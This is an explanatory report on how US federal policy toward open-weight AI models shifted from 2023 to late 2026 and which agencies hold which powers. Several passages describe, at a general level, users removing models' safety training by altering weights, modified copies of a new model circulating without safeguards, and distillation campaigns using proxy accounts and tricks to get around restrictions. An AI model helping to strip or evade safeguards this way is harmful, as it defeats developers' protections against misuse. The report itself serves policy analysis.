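# US Government Policy on Open-Weight AI: How It Has Shifted and What Instruments Remain

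## What open-weight models are and what a government can try to influence

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters, called weights, anyone may download, run and modify. The term usually refers to large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and lets other people use the model only through a service. US federal policy on open-weight models has changed direction twice. Agencies studied the risks in 2023 and 2024, the White House encouraged publication in 2025, and in 2026 the government came to favour American open models while discouraging Chinese ones. How much any of these policies can achieve depends heavily on what a developer gives away when it publishes weights and on who holds the files afterwards.

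### Weights, downloads and services

A language model turns an input, such as a question, into an output through a very long calculation, and the weights are the numbers in that calculation. During training, the developer's software runs the model on enormous numbers of examples and adjusts the weights until the outputs serve the developer's objective. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a study by the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), treats weights as an encoding of what the model has learned. To run the model, a user also needs its architecture (the layout of the calculation) and a program that carries out the calculation.

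Weights are large files. For example, Amazon published a coding model called Ergo on 1 December 2026. It has 1.1 trillion parameters and uses 55 billion of them for each token (a short fragment of text). The smallest official version takes up 626 gigabytes, according to KIberblick's *Amazon Ergo* (2026), an article on a German AI news site. That takes a long time to download but fits on a portable hard drive.

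Most people who use AI never handle a model's weights. They reach the model through a web page or an application programming interface (API), and it runs on someone else's servers. Whoever runs those servers can watch for abuse, filter requests, cut off a customer or replace the model. Someone who downloads the weights takes over these powers. The same model may be offered both ways. Millward (2026) reported in *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* that customers can use Ergo through Bedrock, Amazon's model service, or download the weights and run them on their own hardware.

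Many users of open-weight models use them through a hosting provider, a company that runs the model on its own servers and sells access. To the customer this looks much like a closed service, but the host, not the developer, sees the traffic and decides who gets access.

### Why "open-weight" does not mean "open-source"

Politicians and companies often call these models "open source", a software term for programs whose code anyone can read, change and share. In 2024 the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition for software, issued the Open Source AI Definition. It requires that people be free to use a system for any purpose without asking permission, and to study, modify and share it. To support those freedoms, the developer must supply the parameters, the complete code used to train and run the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person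 to build a substantially equivalent system. The same requirements apply to anything offered as "open source weights".

The definition requires only a detailed description of training data that developers cannot legally share. The Initiative explains in its *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* that it wanted open-source AI to be possible in fields such as medicine, where the law may forbid sharing records.

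Ergo meets only the weaker test. Anyone may download it, use it commercially, alter it and sell the result. But Amazon wrote its own licence, and KIberblick lists several conditions in it that the Initiative's definition rules out, because the definition requires freedom to use the system for any purpose without asking permission. A hosting provider whose corporate group takes in more than $20 million over twelve months needs a separate contract with Amazon, even if hardly any of that revenue comes from Ergo. Every user must also follow an acceptable use policy, which among other things forbids deliberately getting around the model's safeguards.

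Ergo is typical in this respect. When volunteers tested the Initiative's definition, the models that passed were mainly research projects such as OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, and Pythia, from the non-profit group EleutherAI. Meta's Llama 2, Microsoft's Phi-2, Mistral's Mixtral and xAI's Grok all failed. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of the sixteen notable open releases it examined supplied the information about data that the definition requires. Usage in China is just as loose. People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) notes that "open source", applied to AI models, refers primarily to open weights. A policy that used the term strictly would miss nearly every model policymakers are arguing about. For most questions of security and trade, the weights matter more than the licence, since a downloaded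 file works the same whatever terms came with it.

### What changes once the weights are out

A developer cannot recall an open-weight model once it is published. It can take the files down from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, but people who already have copies can still pass them on. NTIA gives the example of the French company Mistral AI, which released Mixtral 8x7B through BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol designed so that no single party controls it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls open-weight releases "one-directional" because a closed model can be opened later but an open one can never be closed. The framework carries some weight on this point because one of the two organisations behind it, the Chinese company Z.ai, publishes leading open models. Flaws are also harder to fix after an open release. The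 operator of a closed model can correct a flaw for every user at once, whereas a corrected open model helps only those who install it. National borders do little to stop copies from spreading, so *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda drawn up by scientists from several countries, treats the misuse of open weights as a shared international problem.

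Users can also change the models they download. The most common method is fine-tuning, or training the model further on new examples, such as legal documents or text in a language the developer neglected. Quantization stores each weight with less precision so the model needs less memory. Pruning removes weights that contribute little, and merging combines the weights of several models. NTIA observed that such customization typically takes far less skill, money and computing power than training a model from scratch.

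The results are derivative models, a term that also covers the products of distillation. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another to reproduce its abilities. This requires many of the original's answers but not its weights, so a closed model can have derivatives too. Fear of distillation is part of why the leading American laboratories keep even their older models closed, according to *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, an October 2026 paper from the Manhattan Institute, a think tank.

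Developers train their models to refuse certain requests, such as help with a cyberattack, but users of an open-weight model can undo that training by altering the weights, and they have repeatedly done so. On 2 December, one day after Ergo's release, KIberblick reported that versions without the safeguards were already circulating on Hugging Face, in breach of the licence. Users can sometimes talk a closed model out of a refusal, but its operator can notice and respond. Users can also weaken safeguards without meaning to. Tse and colleagues point to research in which fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data weakened a model's safeguards.

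A developer who wants lasting protection therefore has to act before publication, mainly by controlling what the model learns. The Chinese company Moonshot AI says it did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro by cutting hacking data before it released the weights (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes such filtering as useful for making open models that lack harmful abilities and resist attempts to train them back in, but warns that filtering can make errors and is difficult to apply at scale.

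Finally, anyone with enough hardware can run published weights, but the amount needed varies widely. Ergo needs at least four or eight of Nvidia's current data-centre chips, depending on the type. Other open models are small enough to run on a personal device (Hedlin, 2026, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*). *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 open language models and found that small ones, with fewer than 10 billion parameters, drew roughly three quarters of all downloads.

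A model's hardware requirements affect how much influence a government can have over its use. Few people can run the largest models at home, so most users depend on a cloud company or hosting provider, which a government can identify and contact. NTIA noted in 2024 that large and heavily used models are more likely to rely on commercial data centres, which affects how well legal tools such as takedown requests can work. A model that runs on a laptop needs no such company. Even for the largest models, the government's advantage is partial, because quantization keeps lowering the hardware they need and many data centres are outside American jurisdiction.

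### Who publishes the leading open models

In late 2026 most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, and People's Daily describes it as the largest open model in the world. Moonshot announced the model in October, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported on 5 November that the weights were available on Hugging Face. The other main Chinese model families are DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and Z.ai's GLM.

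The most prominent new American open-weight model is Amazon's Ergo. In its announcement, Amazon (2026) ranked Ergo first among American open-weight models on all seven coding benchmarks it reported, though behind Kimi K3.1 Pro on several. Nvidia publishes the Nemotron models, and Thinking Machines Lab, an American start-up, publishes Inkling. OpenAI and Google also have open families (GPT-OSS and Gemma), but they keep their best models closed, as does Anthropic. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months on average in 2026.

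Chinese models also lead in use. Lambert and Brand found that their cumulative downloads passed those of American models in the summer of 2025 and reached 1.15 billion by March 2026, compared with 723 million for American models. Downloads are a crude measure of use, because automated systems repeatedly fetch the same file, while a company that serves millions of customers may download it once. A single family, Qwen, also accounts for 942 million of the Chinese downloads, many of them of small models. But the other indicators also show Chinese models ahead. By February 2026, 70 per cent of the new derivative models that Lambert and Brand counted were built on Chinese models.

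Some of those derivatives come from American companies. 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site, summarises a Hugging Face study of the first seven months of 2026. Most open models of more than 100 billion parameters that American organisations released in that period were adaptations of Chinese models. The count needs some care because it includes files that a company has only compressed or converted to suit particular chips. The chipmaker AMD, for example, uploaded many such conversions but no original model of that size. Even so, a rule that sorts models into "American" and "Chinese" will cover many that are in some sense both.

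### Three points of influence and four test cases

NTIA grouped the government's options by their stance toward open weights: restrict them, monitor them and prepare to act, or accept and promote them. To judge a particular instrument, it is more useful to ask when in a model's life it takes effect.

A government can try to influence a developer's decision to publish a model's weights. Where the law allows, it may require or request tests, ask for changes, or forbid the release. Its influence is strongest at this point because nobody outside the company has the weights yet, but it gets only one such opportunity per model. It also has this opportunity mainly with developers within its reach, and Moonshot, a Chinese company, does not need US permission to publish.

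After a model's weights are published, the government cannot collect the copies, but it can still influence access. It can put pressure on the organizations through which most people obtain or use a model: websites that distribute weights, hosting providers, cloud companies, and the businesses and public agencies that buy AI products. This pressure can make a model harder or riskier to use openly in the United States, but it has little effect on someone who already has the weights and a machine to run them on.

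The government can also fund, buy or otherwise support alternative open models that it would prefer people to use. This requires no control over anyone's files, and it can influence users abroad whom a US ban would not reach. However, it is slow, and the unwanted model remains available.

Four cases serve to test each instrument:

1. An American developer is about to publish a strong model's weights. Everything is still possible, including filtering the training data, limiting early access to vetted researchers, or not publishing at all.
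2. An American model's weights are already public. Ergo has been in this position since 1 December 2026, and altered copies exist that Amazon did not make and cannot withdraw.
3. An American hosting provider serves a Chinese developer's open weights. The Manhattan Institute mentions Amazon, Microsoft, Together AI and Fireworks among the companies that can do this. The model is Chinese, but the servers, the contracts and the customer's data are in the hands of an American firm.
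4. An American company sells a product built on a modified Chinese model. Its customers may have no idea where the model came from.

Case 4 is the hardest to trace and define. Lambert and Brand relied on a Hugging Face tag that names a model's parent, but a company that never uploads its modified model there leaves no such tag. If the company used distillation instead of fine-tuning, its product may contain none of the original Chinese weights. Any rule on "Chinese models" would have to specify whether that product counts as one.

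## How the federal position moved from studying open weights to promoting American ones

Federal policy on open weights began on 30 October 2023, when President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI safety. In section 4.6, he told the Commerce Department to study and advise on powerful models whose weights are public. According to the order (Federal Register, 2023), publishing weights can greatly help innovation but also brings "substantial security risks", for instance because users can remove a model's safeguards.

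### The study Biden ordered in 2023

Section 4.6 gave the Secretary of Commerce, working through the head of NTIA, 270 days to consult the public and send the president a report with policy and regulatory recommendations. The consultation had to cover the risks of people fine-tuning the models or removing their safeguards, and the benefits for innovation and research, including AI safety research. It also had to cover the "voluntary, regulatory, and international mechanisms" that might manage those risks and benefits.

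Section 4.6 did not bind developers, but regulation was plainly among the options. Other parts of the order went further. One required developers of the largest models to report on their training to the government. Another directed the Department of Homeland Security to recommend ways of regulating or overseeing models that could help someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and listed the models' "publication" among the activities to consider.

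The study covered only what the order called dual-use foundation models. Such a model had to meet four conditions:

- It was trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision (learning from the data itself, without human labels).
- It had at least tens of billions of parameters.
- People could use it in a wide range of contexts.
- It performed at a high level on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health or safety, or someone could easily modify it to do so.

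The order gave three examples of such tasks: helping non-experts make or obtain weapons of mass destruction, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and evading human control through deception.

The last condition suited open models well because anyone can retrain them. A model qualified if a user could easily turn it into a dangerous one, even if it had built-in safeguards. Officials were therefore to judge a model by what it could do after someone had altered it. The drafters did not define "widely available", but they gave weights posted on the internet as an example.

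The size condition soon became outdated. By the time NTIA published its report, Meta had released Llama 3 8B, which outperformed Llama 2 70B on several benchmarks even though only the older model was large enough to qualify. NTIA also pointed to biological design tools with only hundreds of millions of parameters. The small models that the definition excluded are the ones people download most.

### Why NTIA declined to recommend restrictions

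NTIA opened the consultation on 26 February 2024 with a request for comment, *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models With Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), and set a deadline of 27 March. It received 332 comments, held two public events and published its report at the end of July.

The report focuses on marginal risk, the harm that releasing weights adds beyond what closed models, existing open models and other tools already make possible. NTIA wanted to avoid treating open models more strictly than equally dangerous systems. It compared restricting, monitoring and promoting open weights with marginal risk in mind.

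Restriction could mean a ban on publishing certain weights, export controls, or a staged release in which access widens as the developer learns more about the risks. Supporters argued that restriction could keep models trained on biological data away from people who would misuse them, and could stop rival countries from building on American work. But it would also shut out researchers who study the safety of these models, and could push investment and talent towards more permissive countries. The risks would also remain if other countries kept publishing comparable models. Some commenters added that the First Amendment protects publication.

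The government could promote open weights by standing back, or through subsidies, purchasing rules and regulatory support. Standing back would burden developers least, and openness would help small businesses and academics. However, NTIA thought that standing back would leave the government less able to understand new risks as they developed, and that subsidizing the release of open weights could make those risks worse.

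Monitoring would give the government time to build expertise and let it respond to specific risks without restricting everything. It would also cost money, put reporting duties on companies that might struggle to meet them, and possibly achieve little if officials did it badly.

NTIA recommended monitoring open-weight models. It rejected restrictions "at this time" because there was too little evidence to justify them, but said there was also too little to rule them out permanently. It also argued that a ban would make better evidence harder to gather, because researchers learn about open models by working with them.

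NTIA acknowledged a weakness in this reasoning. Evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might appear only after a developer had released the dangerous model, when nobody could withdraw it. NTIA proposed using closed models as an early warning. The best closed models usually gain new abilities first, so the government could test them to see what open models would be able to do later. NTIA called the time before open models catch up the "policymaking runway".

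Open models now trail closed ones by only about four months on average, according to Epoch AI's estimate for 2026. For cyber abilities, Hedlin cites a July 2026 estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute of four to seven months. NTIA's study took nine months from order to report, so a government that started consulting only when a closed model showed a dangerous ability would probably still be consulting when an open model acquired it. For closed models to provide a useful early warning, officials would need to have decided beforehand what they would do.

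NTIA's three-part plan was meant to prepare them:

1. **Collect evidence.** The government should encourage audits of leading models, open and closed, and compel them where appropriate. It should decide which models need testing before their weights become public, and publish the results as far as possible. For each risk it should keep a set of indicators, a threshold for each indicator and a list of possible responses.
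2. **Evaluate it.** Officials should measure the runway, compare the indicators with the thresholds and hire people who can interpret the results.
3. **Act if needed.** If the marginal risks came to substantially outweigh the marginal benefits, the government could restrict access. The mildest version would let the public use a model only through a hosted service, and the most severe would close off all public access. It could also leave the model alone and act on something else, such as the materials a weapon requires.

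NTIA illustrated this with a hypothetical model that would let someone with a specialised master's degree build a weapon from materials that a specialist supplier sells without legal checks. In that case, the government should consider restricting either that class of model or the materials. If the law already tightly regulated the supplier, the same finding would call for no action. The example is only a template, but it shows that NTIA did not treat a model's abilities as reason enough to stop its publication.

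The plan was also far from operational. NTIA wrote that the government did not yet have the capacity to monitor many of these risks or respond to them effectively. The agency's recommendations were not binding, and the president who received them left office less than six months later.

### The revocation and DeepSeek's R1

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day in office, through Executive Order 14148, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The immediate effect on open weights was small because NTIA had already completed the one consultation and one report that Section 4.6 required. The revocation did end the reporting duty for large models, and made it unlikely that anyone would carry out NTIA's monitoring plan. Three days later, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which gave his advisers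 180 days to produce an AI action plan, according to AI Law Wiki's *America's AI Action Plan*.

Also on 20 January, the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, an open-weight model that works through a problem step by step before answering. Its results were close to those of OpenAI's best reasoning model at the time, and Trump called R1's release a "wake-up call" for American industry.

The rise of Chinese open models could have pushed American policy either way. It was a reason to publish less if Chinese laboratories were learning from what American ones published, but a reason to offer American alternatives if people around the world were starting to build on free Chinese models. The second view prevailed, although the first had supporters inside the administration. Semafor's *Trump’s AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025) describes the plan's support for open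 models as unexpected because of this internal support for publishing less.

It is hard to know how much of this was due to R1. The plan's passage on open models does not name DeepSeek or any other Chinese company. Chatham House's *Trump's AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) sees the passage as an attempt to reverse a wider trend, in which countries seeking more control over their technology found Qwen and DeepSeek an attractive alternative to a contract with an American provider. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, observed that start-ups looking for cheap-to-run models mostly used Qwen, though larger companies were more hesitant. R1 probably made the trend impossible to ignore, but both accounts give Qwen at least as much weight.

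### What the Action Plan said about open models

The White House published the plan on 23 July 2025. Its summary page, *America's AI Action Plan*, lists "Encourage Open-Source and Open-Weight AI" as one of fifteen headings under the goal of accelerating innovation. AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies, has the full passage in plain text in *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025).

The White House gave four reasons for supporting open models:

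- **Innovation.** Start-ups can use them flexibly without depending on the provider of a closed model.
- **Adoption.** Many businesses and governments have sensitive data that they cannot send to an outside company.
- **Research.** Academics often need the weights and training data to run rigorous experiments.
- **Geostrategic value.** Open models could become global standards in some areas of business and in academic research, so the United States needs leading ones "founded on American values".

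The passage also says that whether to release a model openly is "fundamentally up to the developer", but that the government should create "a supportive environment for open models". Most of the recommended actions concern access to computing power and research resources. One is for NTIA, which a year earlier had proposed thresholds for restricting open models, to bring companies and other interested groups together to help small and medium-sized businesses adopt them.

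NTIA had already given the first three reasons in 2024, when it wrote that open weights bring less wealthy developers into the field, reduce the control of a few large companies and let people use AI without sharing their data. The White House added the competition for global influence. The plan's passage on open models mentions no danger from publishing weights. National security comes up elsewhere in the plan, in a call for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models, to lead evaluations of frontier models.

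The plan also distinguished between models by nationality, telling CAISI to study leading Chinese models for censorship and for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's talking points. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, connected this instruction to the growing popularity of Chinese models. NTIA's policy chapters had discussed rival countries mainly as potential users of American weights, but by 2025 the White House was at least as concerned about Americans and their allies using Chinese ones.

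The plan is a statement of policy, not an executive order. Although it leaves the release decision to developers, it gives them no legal right to publish, and a president could abandon the policy without repealing anything.

### The position in December 2026

In 2026 the administration returned to the risks of advanced models and began to organise government testing. On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which invites developers of the most capable models to let the government test the models' cyber abilities before release. Participation is voluntary, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the order does not create formal licensing or require approval in advance.

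Officials presented the details of the framework to technology companies on 4 August. It covered only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities and exempted open models from American companies, according to *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) in the Wall Street Journal. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reported an exemption for open models, citing three people familiar with the policy.

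These reports rely on unnamed sources because the framework is not public. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reported that the White House had no plans to release it, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* found in September that it was still unreleased. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that most open-source developers did not get an advance look at it either.

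The exemption may not last. About a week after the August meeting, WIRED reported that the White House was preparing to bring open models into the framework. *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (PYMNTS, 2026) and *消息称白宫态度转变拟扩大AI监管，开放模型也将被纳入* (凤凰网科技, a Chinese news site, 2026) summarise the story. A White House official expected the change within months, and it would apply to open models that reached the level of Anthropic's Mythos models and OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

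The motive was partly commercial. If only closed models had government approval, companies might avoid open ones even when they were cheaper, and American developers might then lose interest in making open models. But officials recognised that a test lasting up to 30 days could slow developers down. It is unclear whether the White House has since made the change.

The question is becoming urgent because, if the UK institute's estimate of the lag holds, open models should match the cyber abilities of July's best closed models between November 2026 and February 2027. The first to do so may well be Chinese, since most of the strongest open models are. The framework covers only American developers, so extending it to open models would still leave out the Chinese ones.

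Federal support for American open models also has limits. In August the White House left open-weight AI off its list of fifteen technologies critical to national security, and its science and technology office (OSTP) still owed an AI plan, according to Stan (2026) in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*. Industry wanted more support, and in July 25 technology companies argued in an open letter that American leadership in AI depends on building an open-model ecosystem, as Prior (2026) reported in *Nvidia (NASDAQ: NVDA) And Tech Giants Push For Open-Weight AI*.

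Chinese open models remain legal to download and use. In *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, Zhou (2026) wrote in mid-October that the government had not put Chinese developers on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's export blacklist, over allegations that they had distilled American models. Zhou described a policy of discouragement that includes banning government purchases and supporting American competitors.

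In practice, an American developer publishing the weights of a strong model (case 1) needs no federal permission and, as far as public reports show, is not asked to submit the model for government testing. A company may still host a Chinese model or build a product on one (cases 3 and 4), but the federal government would prefer that it use a different model.

### Reversal or continuity?

The legal position of American developers has barely moved. There is no sign that any federal rule has ever singled out the publication of model weights and forbidden it:

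- Section 4.6 ordered a study.
- NTIA recommended against restrictions.
- The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, an export regulation that the Trump administration later dropped, controlled the weights of some closed models but exempted published ones.
- The Action Plan left the choice to developers.
- Order 14409 set up voluntary tests.

In *Where the Weight Lies* (November 2026), Meyers was still asking what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether anyone could implement it. Older laws on classified information and arms exports could prevent someone from publishing particular weights, such as those of a model trained on military secrets. But these laws protect the secrets themselves and were not written for AI models.

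Even so, there is a good case for calling the change a reversal. AEI, a Washington think tank, described the Action Plan's support for open models as one of its "most striking departures from the Biden administration". Biden had asked whether the government should restrict open weights, and NTIA had kept that option available. The Trump administration revoked Biden's order, saying it "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime", and asked how to get more businesses to use open models.

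The two policies differ most on testing. NTIA wanted the government to decide which models needed tests before their weights became public, because nobody can recall an open model. It also wanted the government to publish the results where it could. The rules for testing under the August 2026 framework are secret. The government reportedly tests closed models, whose developers can still correct or withdraw them, and exempts American open ones.

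Federal policy on open weights has arguably been continuous across the two administrations. NTIA described its report's recommendations as "embracing openness" in a press release (NTIA, 2024), and in a fact sheet issued the same day it supported making the key components of powerful models widely available (NTIA, 2024). It had also suggested subsidies for open models and praised the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers access to computing power and which the Action Plan proposed to expand. Both administrations wanted a federal body to evaluate advanced models, and neither banned publishing weights. If the White House does start testing open models once they reach a certain level of ability, it will be doing roughly what NTIA proposed.

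On balance, the law has stayed largely the same while the government's aims have largely reversed. Developers were free to publish weights in 2024 and still are. But NTIA wanted officials to agree in advance on what evidence would make them intervene, and the Action Plan's passage on open models sets no such criteria. AEI's phrase overstates the break, since NTIA had endorsed openness a year earlier, though with a plan for what to do if openness turned out to be dangerous.

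The distinction between American and Chinese models is the newest part of the policy, and neither label captures it well. It is also hard to apply, because the Action Plan's passage on open models does not specify whether an American adaptation of a Chinese model counts as American or Chinese.

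## What the Office of Science and Technology Policy and other agencies can do

Much of what the White House has published on open models came from its Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). The office led work on the Action Plan, accused Chinese developers of copying American models, and produced the 2026 strategy that leaves out open weights. However, it cannot stop a developer from publishing a model, and any such power belongs to other agencies or to Congress.

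### An adviser with two titles

Congress created OSTP through the National Science and Technology Policy, Organization, and Priorities Act of 1976, as Sargent and Shea (2014) explain in *The President's Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP)*, a Congressional Research Service report. The office is part of the Executive Office of the President, which includes the president's closest advisers. The president nominates its director, and the Senate must confirm the nominee.

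The director's duties appear in the U.S. Code's *Director; Associate Directors* and the sections after it. The "primary function" is to give advice on the scientific and technical side of issues that reach the highest levels of government. The director also has four more specific duties:

- advise the president on science and technology in areas of national concern, such as the economy and national security
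- evaluate the government's own scientific and technical work
- help the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which prepares the president's budget, to review the research spending that agencies propose
- help the president lead and coordinate federal research programmes

None of these duties allows the director to make rules for companies, issue licences or impose fines. The law also lets the president assign the director "other functions and activities", which could add much more work, but the president cannot give OSTP a power over private developers that the president does not have.

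The current director is Michael Kratsios, whom the Senate confirmed in March 2025. He is also Assistant to the President for Science and Technology, a White House staff job that needs no Senate vote. A later president could appoint different people to the two posts, so it matters which one a document gives a role to. Executive Order 14409, for example, mentions the assistant and not the director.

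When OSTP coordinates agencies around a common plan, each agency still relies on its own legal powers, so OSTP has most influence when it works with an agency that has such powers. *Ushering in a New Golden Age of American Innovation* (Kratsios and Vought, 2026), a July 2026 memo to all departments and agencies, listed research priorities for the 2028 budget. Russell Vought directs OMB, which reviews agencies' budget requests, so they have good reason to follow the memo. But Congress decides how much they get, and the 2028 fiscal year does not begin until October 2027, by which time several more generations of open models will probably have come out.

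### OSTP's record on open models

OSTP invited public comments on the Action Plan in 2025 and received more than 10,000. It led the drafting of the plan and oversees how agencies carry it out, according to a hearing document from the House Science Committee (2026). OSTP therefore had a large part in the decision to promote open models.

On 23 April 2026, OSTP also sent agency heads a memorandum, signed by Kratsios, that accused foreign organisations based mainly in China of industrial-scale distillation campaigns. These organisations allegedly used networks of proxy accounts and tricks for getting around a model's restrictions to extract the abilities of American models, according to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* (2026). If a Chinese company publishes the weights of a model it trained this way, anyone can download abilities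 that the American developer had kept behind a paid service.

In the memo, OSTP promised to encourage American developers to share information, to help them detect distillation and to work with them to hold offenders to account, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model 'Exploitation' by Chinese Rivals* (2026). It did not punish anyone. A day earlier, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved a bill that would authorise sanctions and create a public list of those responsible, as Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026) describes. The think tank IAPS argued in *AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) that the memo needed specific accountability mechanisms to back it up. As an advisory office, OSTP can recommend adding the accused developers to the Entity List but cannot add them itself. The government had not added them by mid-October.

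Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), gives the president's science adviser a smaller role. It puts three departments in charge of designing the tests and the voluntary framework: the Treasury, the Department of War (acting through the National Security Agency, or NSA) and Homeland Security (acting through its cybersecurity agency, CISA). The director of the NSA decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model", meaning that its cyber abilities pass a set threshold. The departments and the NSA director must consult the science adviser, who can object to their decisions but cannot veto them.

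The president can also assign coordination to someone outside OSTP. On 4 October 2026, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" on AI under the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). The intelligence director, Jay Clayton, is also the new "AI czar". *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) names another co-chair, Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. Kupor told Curi that the group might recommend dividing AI regulation among several agencies. The group has 120 days, which would end about the beginning of February 2027. OSTP may still do much of the technical work, but it is not leading the effort.

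### What the August 2026 strategy leaves out

In mid-August the White House published its first National Security Science and Technology Strategy since 1995, according to *White House Releases National Security Science & Technology Strategy* (Willrich, 2026). The 2022 CHIPS and Science Act requires OSTP's director to submit one after each new National Security Strategy. The strategy's appendix updates OSTP's list of critical and emerging technologies, which agencies are supposed to give special attention when they plan research.

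The White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026) lists 14 areas. Stan counted 15, but MeriTalk, a government technology news site, also gives 14. One area is AI and autonomy, whose 12 subfields include robotics, AI security, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and "foundation models, including large language, multimodal, and world systems". None of the subfields mentions open weights, and Stan found no reference to them or to open-source software development anywhere in the document, although the list includes digital assets and brain-computer interfaces. Tucker (2026), in *What Trump's tech strategy means for the military*, called this a "glaring omission".

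The list's omission of open-weight models is weak evidence that the administration has lost interest in them. The White House wrote that the subfields "are not meant to be comprehensive", and open weights would most naturally have been a subfield. The list also sorts technologies by what they do, whereas "open-weight" describes how a developer releases a model. The entry on foundation models covers Amazon's Ergo as much as any closed model, and closed models have no entry of their own either. There is also some evidence of continued interest in an order Trump issued in June, which told defence and intelligence agencies to adapt "the best commercial and open-source technologies" for their work, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). However, the order concerns what the government uses, and "open-source technologies" could mean ordinary software.

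The disclaimer does not fully explain the omission. The Action Plan had presented open models as potential global standards, and they would have fitted into the strategy's passage on shaping international norms and standards or its passage on keeping foreign adversaries out of American technology supply chains. The strategy also cites the Action Plan's proposal for a centre to share information about AI security threats, so the drafters had the plan in mind.

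The omission is therefore fairly good evidence that open weights were not a priority for this strategy, though only weak evidence of indifference. Its practical effect is modest, because an agency that wants to fund research on open models can do so under "foundation models". But the strategy gives a reluctant agency no reason to fund it.

A more detailed plan may settle the matter. The White House wrote that OSTP and the National Security Council "will coordinate" strategies or plans for each technology on the list. Stan described the one for AI as something OSTP "still owes", which is a little strong because the commitment comes from the strategy itself and has no deadline. The White House has not promised to publish the plans. Congress required the overall strategy, but the White House does not cite any law that requires the plans.

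The AI plan does not appear to have been published. In October 2026 the White House's AI website, *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, still featured the Action Plan from July 2025. The new task force may also have superseded work on the plan, since it is preparing its own recommendations to the president.

### Who holds the other powers

Seven other bodies have a role in policy on open models. Some, like OSTP, can only advise, while others have legal authority, technical staff or money.

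| Body | What it can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), Commerce Department | Require licences for exports; restrict risky foreign technology in the United States | Published software and technology generally fall outside its export rules |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), Commerce Department | Test models and advise on the results | Cannot make a developer hand over an unreleased model |
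| National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), Commerce Department | Study a question, advise the president, bring companies together | Cannot enforce its recommendations on AI |
| National Security Agency (NSA) | Decide which models count as covered frontier models | The label leads only to a voluntary process |
| National Cyber Director, White House | Advise on cybersecurity and coordinate agencies | Has only a consulting role in designating models |
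| Office of Management and Budget (OMB), White House | Shape agencies' budget requests and guide their spending | Congress provides the money |
| Energy Department | Fund research and provide supercomputers | Has no say over what private developers publish |

The Commerce Department manages the reviews, although Order 14409 makes it only one of the bodies that the lead departments consult. Curi's sources told her that the reviews take place within Commerce and have already covered leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The NSA has the final say on which models count.

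The administration is also divided on how much oversight it wants. Curi reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles had encouraged some oversight. David Sacks and the Pentagon's Emil Michael were wary of anything that might slow development or reduce competition. Developers could therefore get different signals from different officials.

### Who could act before an American open release

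Suppose an American company plans to publish the weights of a strong new model next month (case 1). OSTP, NTIA and the National Cyber Director could all advise it to wait, filter its training data or give researchers early access, but the company could ignore their advice.

CAISI and the NSA have the expertise to test the model before release, but they need the company to give them access. The testing framework reportedly exempts American open models, though its scope was still unclear in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) listed which models it covers among the unanswered questions. Once the weights are public, CAISI can download and test them without anyone's permission, but by then the results can only warn people who use the model or need to defend against it.

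The government also has no general power to delay the release. Order 14409 allows the government up to 30 days of access before a developer shares a covered model with other trusted partners, but only if the developer agrees. The order creates no licensing system, and an analysis in Just Security argues that the president could not have created one by order alone. The administration would need authority from an existing law or a new one, and courts would quickly block a scheme that had neither.

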